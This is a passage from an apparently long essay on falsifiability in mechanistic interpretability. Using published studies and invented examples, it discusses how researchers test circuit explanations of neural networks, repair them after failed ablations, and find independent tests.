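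Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* uses a score of 0.48 at the same MLP to show that a score settles little without a baseline. If a random direction scored 0.30, the margin would be 0.18 and the claim would survive. If it scored 0.42, the margin would be only 0.06, which would refute the claim if repeated in two seeds. The threshold of 0.10 is also sensible for this sample size. A score near 0.48 on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 0.035. If two such scores vary independently, their difference has a standard error of about 0.05, which is about half the threshold.

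But the condition is weaker than the claim. A "primary" place should matter more than most others, yet under this condition, the claim would still stand if ten other MLPs had larger margins. To forbid that, the researchers would have to add a comparison with the other layers.

The framework also describes ways of evading a stated condition. One is to add the ablated component back to the circuit after every failure. Another, in Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science*, is to set a threshold on the logit difference, then report accuracy instead when the logit difference misses it. Both are hard to hide if the original condition was recorded.

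### Tests derived from the circuit hypothesis

Researchers need not invent every condition themselves. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, started from the general hypothesis that language models carry out their abilities through small subnetworks, and worked out what should be true of an ideal circuit. They derived three strict tests:

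- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit alone should be about as likely to outperform the whole network as to do worse. Shi and colleagues allowed a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should carry no information about the intact network's score on the same prompt.
- *Minimality*: every connection in the circuit should matter. They measured how much the score changed without each connection, and compared this with the change from removing a connection on a random path that they had added to the circuit and assumed to be useless.

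The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit is known. The other four came from trained networks. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit supplies the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues found, completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

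| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass in the main text, fail in an appendix |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

None of the four circuits from trained networks came close to equivalence. They outperformed the whole network on 3% of inputs for induction, 7% for greater-than, 10% for docstrings and 24% for indirect objects. Shi and colleagues could also delete about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

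Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes if the data show no significant departure from the ideal, and a smaller sample makes that easier. The induction circuit passed the independence test with data from 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real departure. Anyone using these tests should record the sample size and the threshold, and check that a bad circuit would probably fail.

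Shi and colleagues also devised two less strict tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The first compares faithfulness. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole network, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits 30% as large. This suggests that the circuits are far from ideal but not arbitrary. The second test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random one. Oddly, when the researchers removed components by substituting activations from altered prompts, removing the entire network did less damage on two of the tasks than removing the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation.

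Shi and colleagues wrote these tests after other people had published the circuits. Failing them refutes the ideal version of the circuit hypothesis, but not necessarily what the original researchers claimed. Wang and colleagues, for example, had required a component to matter only when certain others were missing. Researchers making a future claim can use the tests as a list of outcomes to forbid, as long as they choose the settings first. The forgiving tests let users choose the size of the random circuits and the share of them the circuit must beat, and Shi and colleagues warn that people could adjust such choices until a circuit passes.

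### McCann's four thresholds

*Mechanistic Validity* reported in May 2026 that no known published circuit paper had stated a numerical condition for failure in advance. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a paper from the same month, McCann (2026) set such thresholds before the analysis, for an explanation of an entire small network. McCann trained a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters on sequences of three kinds of brackets. At every position, the network outputs the current symbol, the number of brackets still open, and whether the sequence has been valid so far. According to the explanation, one head counts open brackets, another matches closing brackets to opening ones, and a third tracks whether an error has occurred.

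| Test | Threshold | First network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: average divergence between output probabilities | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.000024 to 0.000190, three of four pass |
| Weights: largest mean squared difference after alignment | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Patching: correlation of predicted and measured effects | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
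| Ablation: correlation of predicted and measured losses | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | the same measurement as in the row above |

The first network missed the first threshold by a factor of 1.74. McCann kept the threshold, called the result a near miss and traced most of the error to the depth output, where the network divides its probability between neighbouring depths. This does not break Popper's rule, because McCann did not repair the explanation. A variant with deliberately damaged depth weights scored almost a thousand times worse, so the test can detect a bad mismatch. All five networks McCann trained this way missed the threshold when tested individually, by factors of up to 4.4.

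For the patching and ablation tests, the original plan used attribution patching to predict the effect of replacing a component's activation. This method multiplies the change in activation by the slope of the loss at the original activation. Its predictions had correlations of −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585 with the measured effects in the five networks. McCann blamed the method. Training drives the loss towards a minimum, where the slope is close to zero and predicts little about large changes. If the loss is x², for example, and a replacement moves x from 0.1 to 2, the slope of 0.2 predicts an increase of 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, but the actual increase is 2² − 0.1² = 3.99.

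McCann switched to integrated gradients, which add up the slope along the whole path between the two activations. For a single activation that moves from a to b, the prediction is

∫₀¹ f′(a + t(b − a)) (b − a) dt = f(b) − f(a).

The right-hand side is the measured effect. The new predictor therefore agrees with the measurement for any network and any explanation, apart from small errors that arise because McCann approximated the integral with 32 steps. The correlations rose to at least 0.9995, but they would have been just as high if McCann had swapped the roles of the depth counter and the bracket matcher.

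Popper's rule permits the diagnosis, but not the new test as a defence of the explanation. The diagnosis, that attribution patching fails on fully trained networks, is testable, and McCann tested it on Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters. Across its six layers, the old predictor correlated with the measured effects at 0.05 and the new one at 0.98. The new test forbids nothing, because no explanation can fail it. McCann agrees, and describes the two passes as checks on the numerical machinery. A real replacement would have derived its predictions from the roles, for instance that ablating the depth counter damages the depth output much more than the report of the current symbol.

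The weight test became empty in a similar way. McCann had planned to compare the network with a hand-written program compiled into a transformer, but the compiler was unavailable, and such a program might not match what the network does. McCann instead compared the network with an annotated copy of the first network, so the difference was zero by construction. McCann also used ten million test samples instead of a hundred million, and replaced a penalty on large weights that would have kept any network from reaching the first threshold. The paper describes this last change as the project's only deviation from the plan, but the other changes were deviations too, and readers can identify them by checking the plan.

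The tests became informative again when McCann applied the account of the first network to four others with the same design, input weights and output weights but separately trained interiors. Three of the four behaved as required, but their weights differed from the first network's by hundreds of times the permitted amount, and predictions about which components matter transferred poorly.

McCann responded with the *rotation hypothesis*, under which separately trained networks compute the same function but the coordinates of their residual streams differ by a rotation. This hypothesis forbids many results. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. If it is trained on one network, it should fail on another and work again after a single rotation of the activations. In the small networks, its explained variance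 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average) was negative at every internal site before the rotation and 0.976 to 0.990 after it. Across nine separately trained versions of Pythia-70m, it ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 before the rotation and from 0.85 to 0.99 after it.

This step is acceptable under Popper's rule because the hypothesis made new predictions, and several came true in networks that had not been used to form it. The evidence is still weaker than it appears from the figures. In the small networks, random noise with the same average and correlations as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a high score does not require matching features. A stricter test is whether the same feature responds at the same moments in both networks. In Pythia-70m, the rotation raised the average correlation at each site from at most 0.075 to between 0.25 and 0.44, which leaves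 much unexplained. McCann also predicted that steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, would transfer after rotation. The experiment that the paper cites as confirmation does not test this prediction, because it applied the vectors without rotation. They transferred badly, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

McCann attributes the failures across networks to the rotation, but the rotation can't account for all of them. If two networks differed only by a rotation of the stream and of every weight that reads from or writes to it, ablating matching heads would have identical effects in both. The correlations of 0.52 to 0.69 show that the effects differ. McCann also tested whether a better search would align the weights. Combined searches over weights and activations, with five settings for each of the four pairs, still left a difference of at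 least about 280 times the threshold. The rotation hypothesis is a promising new claim, but the claim that the first network's component-level account carries over to the others remains refuted.

### Exploration and confirmation

One could object that exploratory work can't follow a plan. Nobody knows which heads to name before looking at the network, and McCann found the rotation hypothesis only because earlier tests had failed. Requiring researchers to state everything beforehand would rule out much of what they discover.

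Mechanistic Validity does not apply such a demand consistently. Under its rules, a claim without a condition stated in advance stays at "Proposed", the lowest of five levels, however good the later evidence is. According to the project, no published circuit is known to have met this requirement, so every published circuit should be at that level. Yet Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* places induction heads at the third level and calls them the strongest candidate for the fourth. That placement is more reasonable than the rule, because researchers have checked induction heads by several methods with different weaknesses, and those results still count without an early record.

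Researchers can answer the objection by labeling exploration and confirmation separately. During exploration they may try any ablation, metric or set of heads. They then write down a claim and test it on something they did not use to choose it. This matters because, as *Same behavior, different mechanism* notes, researchers select a circuit by its score and then report its properties. Suppose they ablate each of the invented network's 48 heads, no head has any real effect, and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.14. The largest apparent effect will still average about 0.31, more than two standard errors, purely because they picked the largest.

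Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* shows that researchers can explore hypotheses freely and still confirm them strictly. Under this method, they must register a prediction before generating the test data. Bugaud applied it to small recurrent networks and rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses against thresholds set in advance. These failures did no harm because Bugaud had not presented the hypotheses as findings. The main prediction then held up on 300 newly trained networks, where 97.8% of the cases it picked out were correct.

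Older claims usually come without such a record, so an assessor has to reconstruct one from the published text. Mechanistic Validity suggests calling a claim with good later evidence "retrospectively well-supported, not prospectively falsifiable". This label is accurate and does little harm to those who made the claim. For a new repair, the record is easy to keep. When ablating the lookup head gives 3.7, the researchers leave the 1 March entry unchanged, mark their search for a backup head as exploration, and date a second entry with four heads and new thresholds before they run the next test.

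## Second step: find the fault and classify the repair

According to the record of 1 March, ablating the lookup head should leave a logit difference of about 1. This prediction depends on the three roles, but also on the averages that replace the head's output, the metric and the prompts. If the experiment gives 3.7, either the explanation or one of these assumptions about the test is wrong, and logic alone cannot determine which. Philosophers call this the *Duhem problem*, after the conventionalist Duhem, who pointed out that physicists can only test hypotheses in groups. As Gershman (2019) notes, the problem seems to imply that supporters of a theory can protect it from refutation for as long as they can supply ad hoc hypotheses.

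Sometimes the test is at fault. Suppose 95% of the reference prompts happened to ask about Anna's object. The average output would then add 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 2 = 4.85 to Anna's logit and 2.15 to Ben's. The rest of the network adds 9 to Anna's and 8 to Ben's, so the difference would be 13.85 − 10.15 = 3.7. The lookup head would seem dispensable even though the explanation describes it correctly.

Researchers can check this diagnosis by counting the prompts. They can also test it on prompts about the map, where the same average would still favour Anna by 2.7. If the rest of the network favours Ben by 1 on those prompts, the network should wrongly answer "Anna". If a backup head had taken over the lookup, the network would still answer "Ben". Blaming the test can therefore satisfy Popper's rule in the same way as any other repair, by adding a testable prediction.

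### Dividing the blame

Bayesians approach the Duhem problem by giving each hypothesis a probability and updating it with Bayes' theorem. Suppose the researchers give the explanation a probability of 0.8 and the soundness of the test a probability of 0.9, and treat the two as independent. The failure cannot happen if the explanation is correct and the test is sound. In the remaining cases, only the explanation is correct (0.08), only the test is sound (0.18), or neither holds (0.02). If the failure is equally likely in all three, the updated probabilities are these numbers divided by their sum, 0.28. The probability that the explanation is correct falls to 0.08 / 0.28, or about 0.29, and the probability that the test is sound falls to 0.18 / 0.28, or about 0.64.

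The last two columns of this table change only the likelihoods. In one column, the failure is a twentieth as likely when only the explanation is wrong as in the remaining cases. In the other, the failure is a fifth as likely when the test is faulty as when the test is sound and the explanation is wrong.

| Explanation | Test | Before the failure | Equal likelihoods | Failure surprising if only the explanation is wrong | Failure surprising if the test is faulty |
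|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Faulty | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Wrong | Sound | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | Faulty | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

With the same starting probabilities, the explanation can end up at 0.73 or at 0.08. Dorling (1982) found the same sensitivity in a case from astronomy, in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*. After Adams corrected an error in one of Laplace's calculations in the nineteenth century, Newton's theory no longer accounted for the observed acceleration of the Moon. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Dorling gave the theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6, and estimated that only about 2% of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by their plausibility, would have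 led anyone to expect the acceleration. The theory then drops only to 0.897, while the assumption drops to 0.003. Even with the two priors swapped, the theory drops only to 0.56, while the assumption drops to 0.067.

Circuit researchers are seldom in the position of those astronomers. If the lookup head is dispensable, dozens of rival explanations will have predicted that result, because any of the other heads might do the lookup. Dorling saw the same difficulty in the social sciences, where plausible rivals usually predict the result that counts against a theory. A researcher therefore needs a specific reason to suspect an ablation before blaming it as readily as the astronomers blamed the tides.

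The calculation can't supply that reason. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) objects that the standard version begs the question against those who think the Duhem problem has no solution, and proposes a different Bayesian one. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, rejects the Bayesian approach altogether and recommends testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately from the main one. This is good advice for circuits, because repeating an ablation with another replacement value or another set of prompts usually takes little work. The probabilities are still useful for deciding which assumption to check first.

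### How much of a score comes from the test

There are many assumptions to check. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind every faithfulness score:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate parts, connections or whole paths
- what value to put in their place
- at which token positions to do so
- whether to remove the signal from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

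They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The 87% score for the indirect-object circuit came from replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, with the allowed token positions specified. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, the score rose substantially. It fell when they ignored token positions or used resampling instead of averages, although the drop from resampling was statistically significant only when they ablated heads. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections at particular positions, so the fairest test should ablate connections and specify positions. That test gave a median score well above 100%, which means the circuit overshot the whole network.

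The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the whole network has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.6 and 0.5. Both pairs average 2.05, so dividing one average by the other gives a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 90% and 500%, which average 295%. On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages, and some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

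*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* later explained most of these extreme scores. It measures unfaithfulness, the distance of a faithfulness score from 1. On one subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections and rose to around 80 for larger circuits. Such scores occurred mainly on prompts where the whole network's own effect was close to zero, because the formula divides by that effect. The undivided gap between circuit and network tended to be smaller on those prompts. The same pattern held for three tasks in two models. An extreme score on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence against a circuit, but the near-zero divisor doesn't explain why the average changes when researchers ablate connections instead of heads.

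There is no standard correction for that choice either, because it can raise or lower scores. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's parts, instead of only the connections in the circuit, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But Miller and colleagues had found higher scores with connections than with whole heads, though on a different task and metric.

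The settings also affect which circuit researchers find, as Mahale's thousands of combinations showed. Even circuits with similar error rates can have few connections in common. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the settings for a language model with about a billion parameters. On the greater-than task, one combination produced a circuit of 10 connections and another a circuit of 28. These circuits disagreed with the whole network on 20% and 19% of prompts, but they shared only 3 of the 35 connections found in either (an overlap of 0.086). On the indirect-object task, two circuits shared 1 of 14 connections. That comparison is less informative because both circuits disagreed with the network on 69% of prompts, so neither explains its behavior well.

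Some results hardly depend on the ablation method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add 1 to every sum. Ablating the heads thought to be responsible made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether the researchers replaced their outputs with zeros, averages or values chosen for each prompt. If a counterexample holds under that kind of comparison, critics can no longer attribute it to the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes such a check by repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with averages, because zero has no special meaning in a network.

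*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that patching made good scores much easier to get than mean ablation did, but produced less satisfying circuits. A researcher who switches from mean ablation to patching after a failure may therefore be switching to an easier test.

### Seven kinds of repair

Once the checks have ruled out a fault in the test, the researchers have to change the explanation. The same kind of repair can make the explanation more or less testable, depending on what the researchers commit to.

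| Repair | Lowers testability when | Raises testability when |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a component | it has no role, so any result for it is acceptable | its role implies effects on other prompts |
| Narrowing the scope | the new limit merely leaves out the prompts that failed | the limit comes from an identified step, and the claim also says what happens beyond it |
| Splitting the behaviour into cases | researchers assign prompts to cases after seeing the results | a stated feature of the prompt decides the case, and each circuit should fail on the other's prompts |
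| Positing a backup | nobody says which part takes over or by how much | a named part should take over by a stated amount |
| Renaming a role | the new description is vaguer | the new role implies a different output for some patch |
| Loosening a threshold | always, if nothing else changes | a further claim says where the extra error comes from |
| Allowing a more flexible mapping | researchers fit a new mapping to each result | they fix the mapping and apply it to new inputs |

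Renaming is the easiest of these to overlook. If researchers change the owner head's role from "stores the owner's name" to "carries information about the owner", almost any patching result will fit. But they might instead give it another precise role, such as storing the last name before the object. Both precise roles imply that the network will answer "Anna" for "Anna has the key", but for "Anna, unlike Ben, has the key", the new role implies that it will answer "Ben".

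A test can become easier to pass even when its numerical threshold stays the same. With McCann's changed predictor, the threshold was still 0.99, but the quantity that had to exceed it was replaced with one that would do so for any explanation.

Judging a repair that posits backup heads depends largely on whether researchers can identify those heads reliably. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of finding them in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. One ranks heads by the effect of ablating each alone, and the other by the effect of ablating each when other heads are ablated too. The score is the probability that a backup head ranks above a non-backup head, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four replacement methods, single ablation scored between 0.60 and 0.75, and the joint method between 0.94 and 0.97. Researchers who posit a backup can therefore be expected to name the head,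 although a good ranking doesn't establish what that head does.

### A hundred predictions

Counting predictions shows the effect of some repairs. Another invented network has 20 heads, and an explanation of it covers five types of prompt, A to E. For each head and each type, the explanation predicts whether ablating the head matters, meaning that the logit difference falls by more than 1. That makes 100 predictions, each forbidding one outcome. An experiment then shows that head 17 matters on type D, contrary to the prediction.

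By Popper's comparison of potential falsifiers, a repaired version is strictly weaker than the original if it forbids only part of what the original forbids. Here is how five repairs compare:

| Repair | Predictions | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Make no claim about head 17 on type D | 99 | strictly weaker |
| Add head 17 to the circuit without a role | 95 | strictly weaker |
| Drop type D | 80 | strictly weaker |
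| Say that head 17 matters on type D, and nothing else | 100 | not comparable |
| Give head 17 a role that also covers a new type, F | 120 | not comparable |

Adding head 17 without assigning it a role removes the five predictions about it, because the explanation is now compatible with any result for that head. Dropping type D removes one prediction for each of the 20 heads. Neither repair adds a prediction, so both repaired versions are strictly weaker than the original.

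The role changes more. It keeps 99 of the old predictions, reverses the one about head 17 on type D, and adds 20 about type F, for a total of 120. The original would be falsified if head 17 mattered on type D, and the repaired version would be falsified if it didn't. So, as with Neptune, neither set of falsifiers contains the other, however many predictions the new version adds.

The totals are therefore a poor substitute for examining the predictions. The version with 99 loses least, but it only excuses a single failure. The version with 100 just writes the counterexample into the explanation. Its only new prohibition is one the researchers already know the network obeys, so it fails the first question in the working version of Popper's rule. The version with 120 passes because it makes claims about type F that played no part in the repair. Most of those claims will be that some head does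 not matter, which is probably true of most heads anyway. The claim to test first is that head 17 matters on type F.

### Exceptions and guilty steps

Narrowing the scope always removes predictions, but we learn more from some ways of narrowing it than from others. Lakatos studied the difference in *Proofs and Refutations*, published as articles in 1963 and 1964 and as a book in 1976. In it, an imaginary class discusses Leonhard Euler's conjecture that every polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. The formula holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but fails for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it (16 − 24 + 12 = 4).

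Lakatos calls one response *exception-barring*, which means restricting the claim to cases that seem safe, such as polyhedra without dents or holes. The restricted claim is true, but it excludes many dented solids that satisfy the formula and doesn't explain why the hollow cube doesn't.

The alternative is *lemma-incorporation*. A lemma is an intermediate step in a proof, and this method finds the step that the counterexample breaks and makes it a condition of the theorem. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof begins by removing one face and stretching the remaining surface flat. That is impossible for the hollow cube, whose inner and outer surfaces are not connected. The improved theorem covers polyhedra that can be stretched flat in this way, with further conditions for other steps that fail. It too is weaker than Euler's conjecture, but anyone can check whether a new solid meets the condition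 before counting its corners.

The steps of a circuit's algorithm can serve as lemmas. When the network with three heads answers "Carl" to a question about Ben's map, exception-barring restricts the explanation to lists of two people. To incorporate a lemma, researchers would check each head on the prompts that fail. Suppose they find that the lookup head attends mostly to the last object in the list instead of the one in the question. They could then repair the explanation by stating that the network answers correctly if that head attends mostly to the object in the question, and otherwise names the owner of whatever object the head attends to.

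Researchers can measure attention without looking at the answer, so they can use this condition to sort new prompts in advance. It might predict success on some lists of four people and failure on some lists of two. If they instead decided that the head had "attended properly" whenever the answer was right, the condition would exclude exactly the failures, and they would again be barring exceptions.

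The same distinction applies to splitting a behaviour into cases. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* supports such splits. It compared the circuits that GPT-2 small uses for subject–verb agreement on individual prompts and found that the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. The paper concludes that models use different circuits for different templates and that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable.

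But circuits that look different may do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for one copying task, using words from different frequency bands. The circuits differed between bands, but when each was tested on the other bands, its supposedly specialised connections helped there too. The differences therefore don't show that the model treats rare words separately. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect real differences, since it found them in small networks trained to follow two different rules, but it could have missed differences of roughly one to three percentage points of accuracy.

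Low overlap is therefore not enough to justify a split. The model may well use different computations for the templates, since changing sentence structure is a bigger change than using rarer words. To show that it does, researchers would have to test each group's circuit on the other group's prompts and find that it fails.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The last repair in the list can remove every prediction. Some explanations describe a variable that the network computes but don't tie it to particular heads. For instance, a network might complete indirect-object sentences by working out whether two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. To test this, researchers need an *alignment map*, which translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, one or more of which should hold the variable. They replace those coordinates with their values from another prompt, translate the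 result back into activations and run the rest of the network. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, as in Mechanistic Validity's subject–verb example.

If a simple map fails, researchers can try a more flexible one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. They allow any map that can be reversed without losing information, and make five assumptions:

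1. The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly on all interventions that use values from actual inputs.

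The proof works through the layers one at a time. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, so the map can look up the value that the algorithm would give its variable. After the experimenter swaps that value, the map must translate the new value back into activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map therefore does all of the algorithm's computation, while the network only has to distinguish the inputs and produce the outputs.

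The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training, if one ignores rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail in principle. The theorem proves only that the map exists, not that researchers could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

The experiments show that such maps can be learned, at least in some cases. Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm that distinguishes ABAB from ABBA on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A flexible non-linear map achieved perfect accuracy on untrained, randomly initialized models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost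 perfectly from the start of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

Two other results suggest that, in practice, a map can't always make an algorithm fit a network. In a smaller network that judged whether two pairs of inputs were alike, one of the three algorithms stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for it, so the failure doesn't contradict the theorem. In the indirect-object task, the learned map did badly on test prompts containing names that had not appeared in training.

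In Popper's terms, "some linear map makes the algorithm fit" forbids more than "some reversible map makes it fit", because every reversible linear map is also a reversible map. Moving from the first claim to the second after a failure therefore strictly weakens the hypothesis, and under the five assumptions, no result of this kind of intervention could contradict the second claim. But a particular non-linear map, fixed after training, gives a definite prediction for every new name, and those predictions can fail.

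Restricting researchers to linear maps reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that chooses "is" or "are" by the number of the subject, and that also has a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no effect on anything. Let g be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let n be −1 for singular and +1 for plural. A linear map can use the coordinates g and n − g. For "The man next to the counter", these are −1 and 0. Replacing the first with its value from a sentence about a woman gives +1 and 0, which translates back to g = 1 and n = 1. The verb changes from "is" to "are", as if gender controlled it, although the network never uses the gender neuron. In this example, running the network normally on "The woman next to the counter" exposes the illusion, because it still gives "is". The paper also reports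 that a standard search with linear maps finds such spurious features in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Philosophers had already met this problem when asking what makes a physical system a computer. Early accounts required only some mapping from the system's states to those of a computation, and critics objected that this was far too easy to satisfy. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. This suggests that a researcher who wants a more flexible map after a failed test could fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, and test the original map on names that were not used to fit it. If the untrained copy scores just as well, the trained network's high score is no evidence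 that training produced the algorithm.

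## Third step: find an independent test

Suppose the researchers have ruled out a fault in the test and have named a backup head to explain why ablating the lookup head leaves a logit difference of 3.7. This repair forbids something new, so it passes the first question in the working version of Popper's rule. The next question is whether anyone has tested what it forbids. That requires an *independent test*, one that the repair could fail and whose result the researchers didn't use to make the repair.

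### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call a result independent may mean any of three things:

- *New*: nobody knew the result when the researchers made the repair.
- *Unused*: the researchers did not rely on the result, or on the data behind it, to make the repair.
- *Different errors*: the method can go wrong, but for other reasons than the method that led to the repair.

Each can hold without the other two, as three results offered in support of the backup head show:

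| Result | New | Unused | Different errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| After making the repair, the researchers calculate how often the network answered correctly in the runs that gave 3.7 | yes | no | no |
| Last year a colleague published the same ablation for another set of prompts, but the researchers never looked at it | no | yes | no |
| The head's weights suggest that it copies names, which is one reason why the researchers chose it | no | no | yes |

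The percentage in the first row is new, but a repair built to explain those runs was almost certain to match it. The colleague's result is a fairer test because nobody adjusted the repair to fit it. It would still be misleading if the same faulty averages went into both ablations. Reading the weights avoids that problem, but the researchers would have picked another head if the weights had looked different.

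Popper's rule mainly requires results that were not used to make the repair, a condition called use-novelty. Requiring the results also to be new mainly helps outsiders trust them. Neither condition protects against a mistake that two experiments share, so it is best to change the method as well.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) combined two methods in this way in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. According to the weights, a number's attention score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by one, while its position changes the score by only about 0.31 on average. Removing the effect of position on attention should therefore not reduce accuracy. When they set this effect to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. A misread weight and a badly designed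 ablation are unlikely to lead to the same wrong conclusion.

### Seven kinds of test

The tests in this table run roughly from the easiest for a wrong repair to pass to the hardest.

| Test | How a wrong repair could still pass |
|---|---|
| Fresh prompts of the same type | It fits this type of prompt for the wrong reason |
| New types of prompt that the repair covers | It happens to agree with the real mechanism there too |
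| Another kind of intervention | The real mechanism reacts to the intervention in the same way |
| Predictions read from the weights | The weights look right, but later parts cancel or ignore the output |
| Other training seeds or models | The same coincidence recurs in networks that the researchers had not seen |
| A hand-built replacement | A network built from the wrong explanation closely matches the real one |
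| Networks with a planted mechanism | The method accepts a false explanation even where the true one is known |

Testing a repaired explanation on fresh prompts can reveal that it fits only accidental features of the old ones. Tests with unfamiliar names revealed this problem in the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues. New types of prompt provide a harder test. Gao and Gao's attention formula passed one such test and failed another.

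The explanation of the model that learned to add 1 to every sum held up under other kinds of ablation. Tests on new networks supported Bugaud's main prediction but counted against McCann's account of which components matter.

A planted mechanism is a special case because it tests the method instead of the repair. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no difference in language models, a result that would have meant little if they had not also checked their method on small networks with two known rules. But a method that works on a planted mechanism may still fail on a network whose computation is less neatly arranged.

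The order is only a rule of thumb, since a test near the top of the table can catch a mistake that tests further down miss. Suppose that, under the repair, the backup head copies the stored owner of the object, but it actually copies the last name before the object. Both roles give the same answer on "Anna has the key", so thousands of fresh prompts of that form would not separate them. Patching from a prompt about the map would not either, and testing networks trained from other seeds may not help, since they could contain the same kind of head. The earlier prompt "Anna, unlike Ben, has the key" separates them because Anna is the owner but Ben is the last name before the key. Researchers should therefore write down the most plausible rival before choosing a test, then look for a result that would differ between it and the repair.

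### How many explanations pass the usual criteria

There may be far more rival explanations than anyone would think to write down. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if ideal data could single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether interpretability researchers' explanations are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough for a computer to list the candidates.

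Their main example computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways:

- They listed the possible circuits, ran each without the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations at every step. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
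- They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. Here they found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The totals overstate how much some of these explanations differ. In another network of the same size, four formulas passed, but two of them use the same neurons and differ only in the labels. A neuron that signals that both inputs are 1 in one formula signals that they are not both 1 in the other. Most readers would count these as one explanation. Other candidates differ in which neurons perform the computation or which steps it includes, and a researcher who had found only one of them would probably have published it as the circuit.

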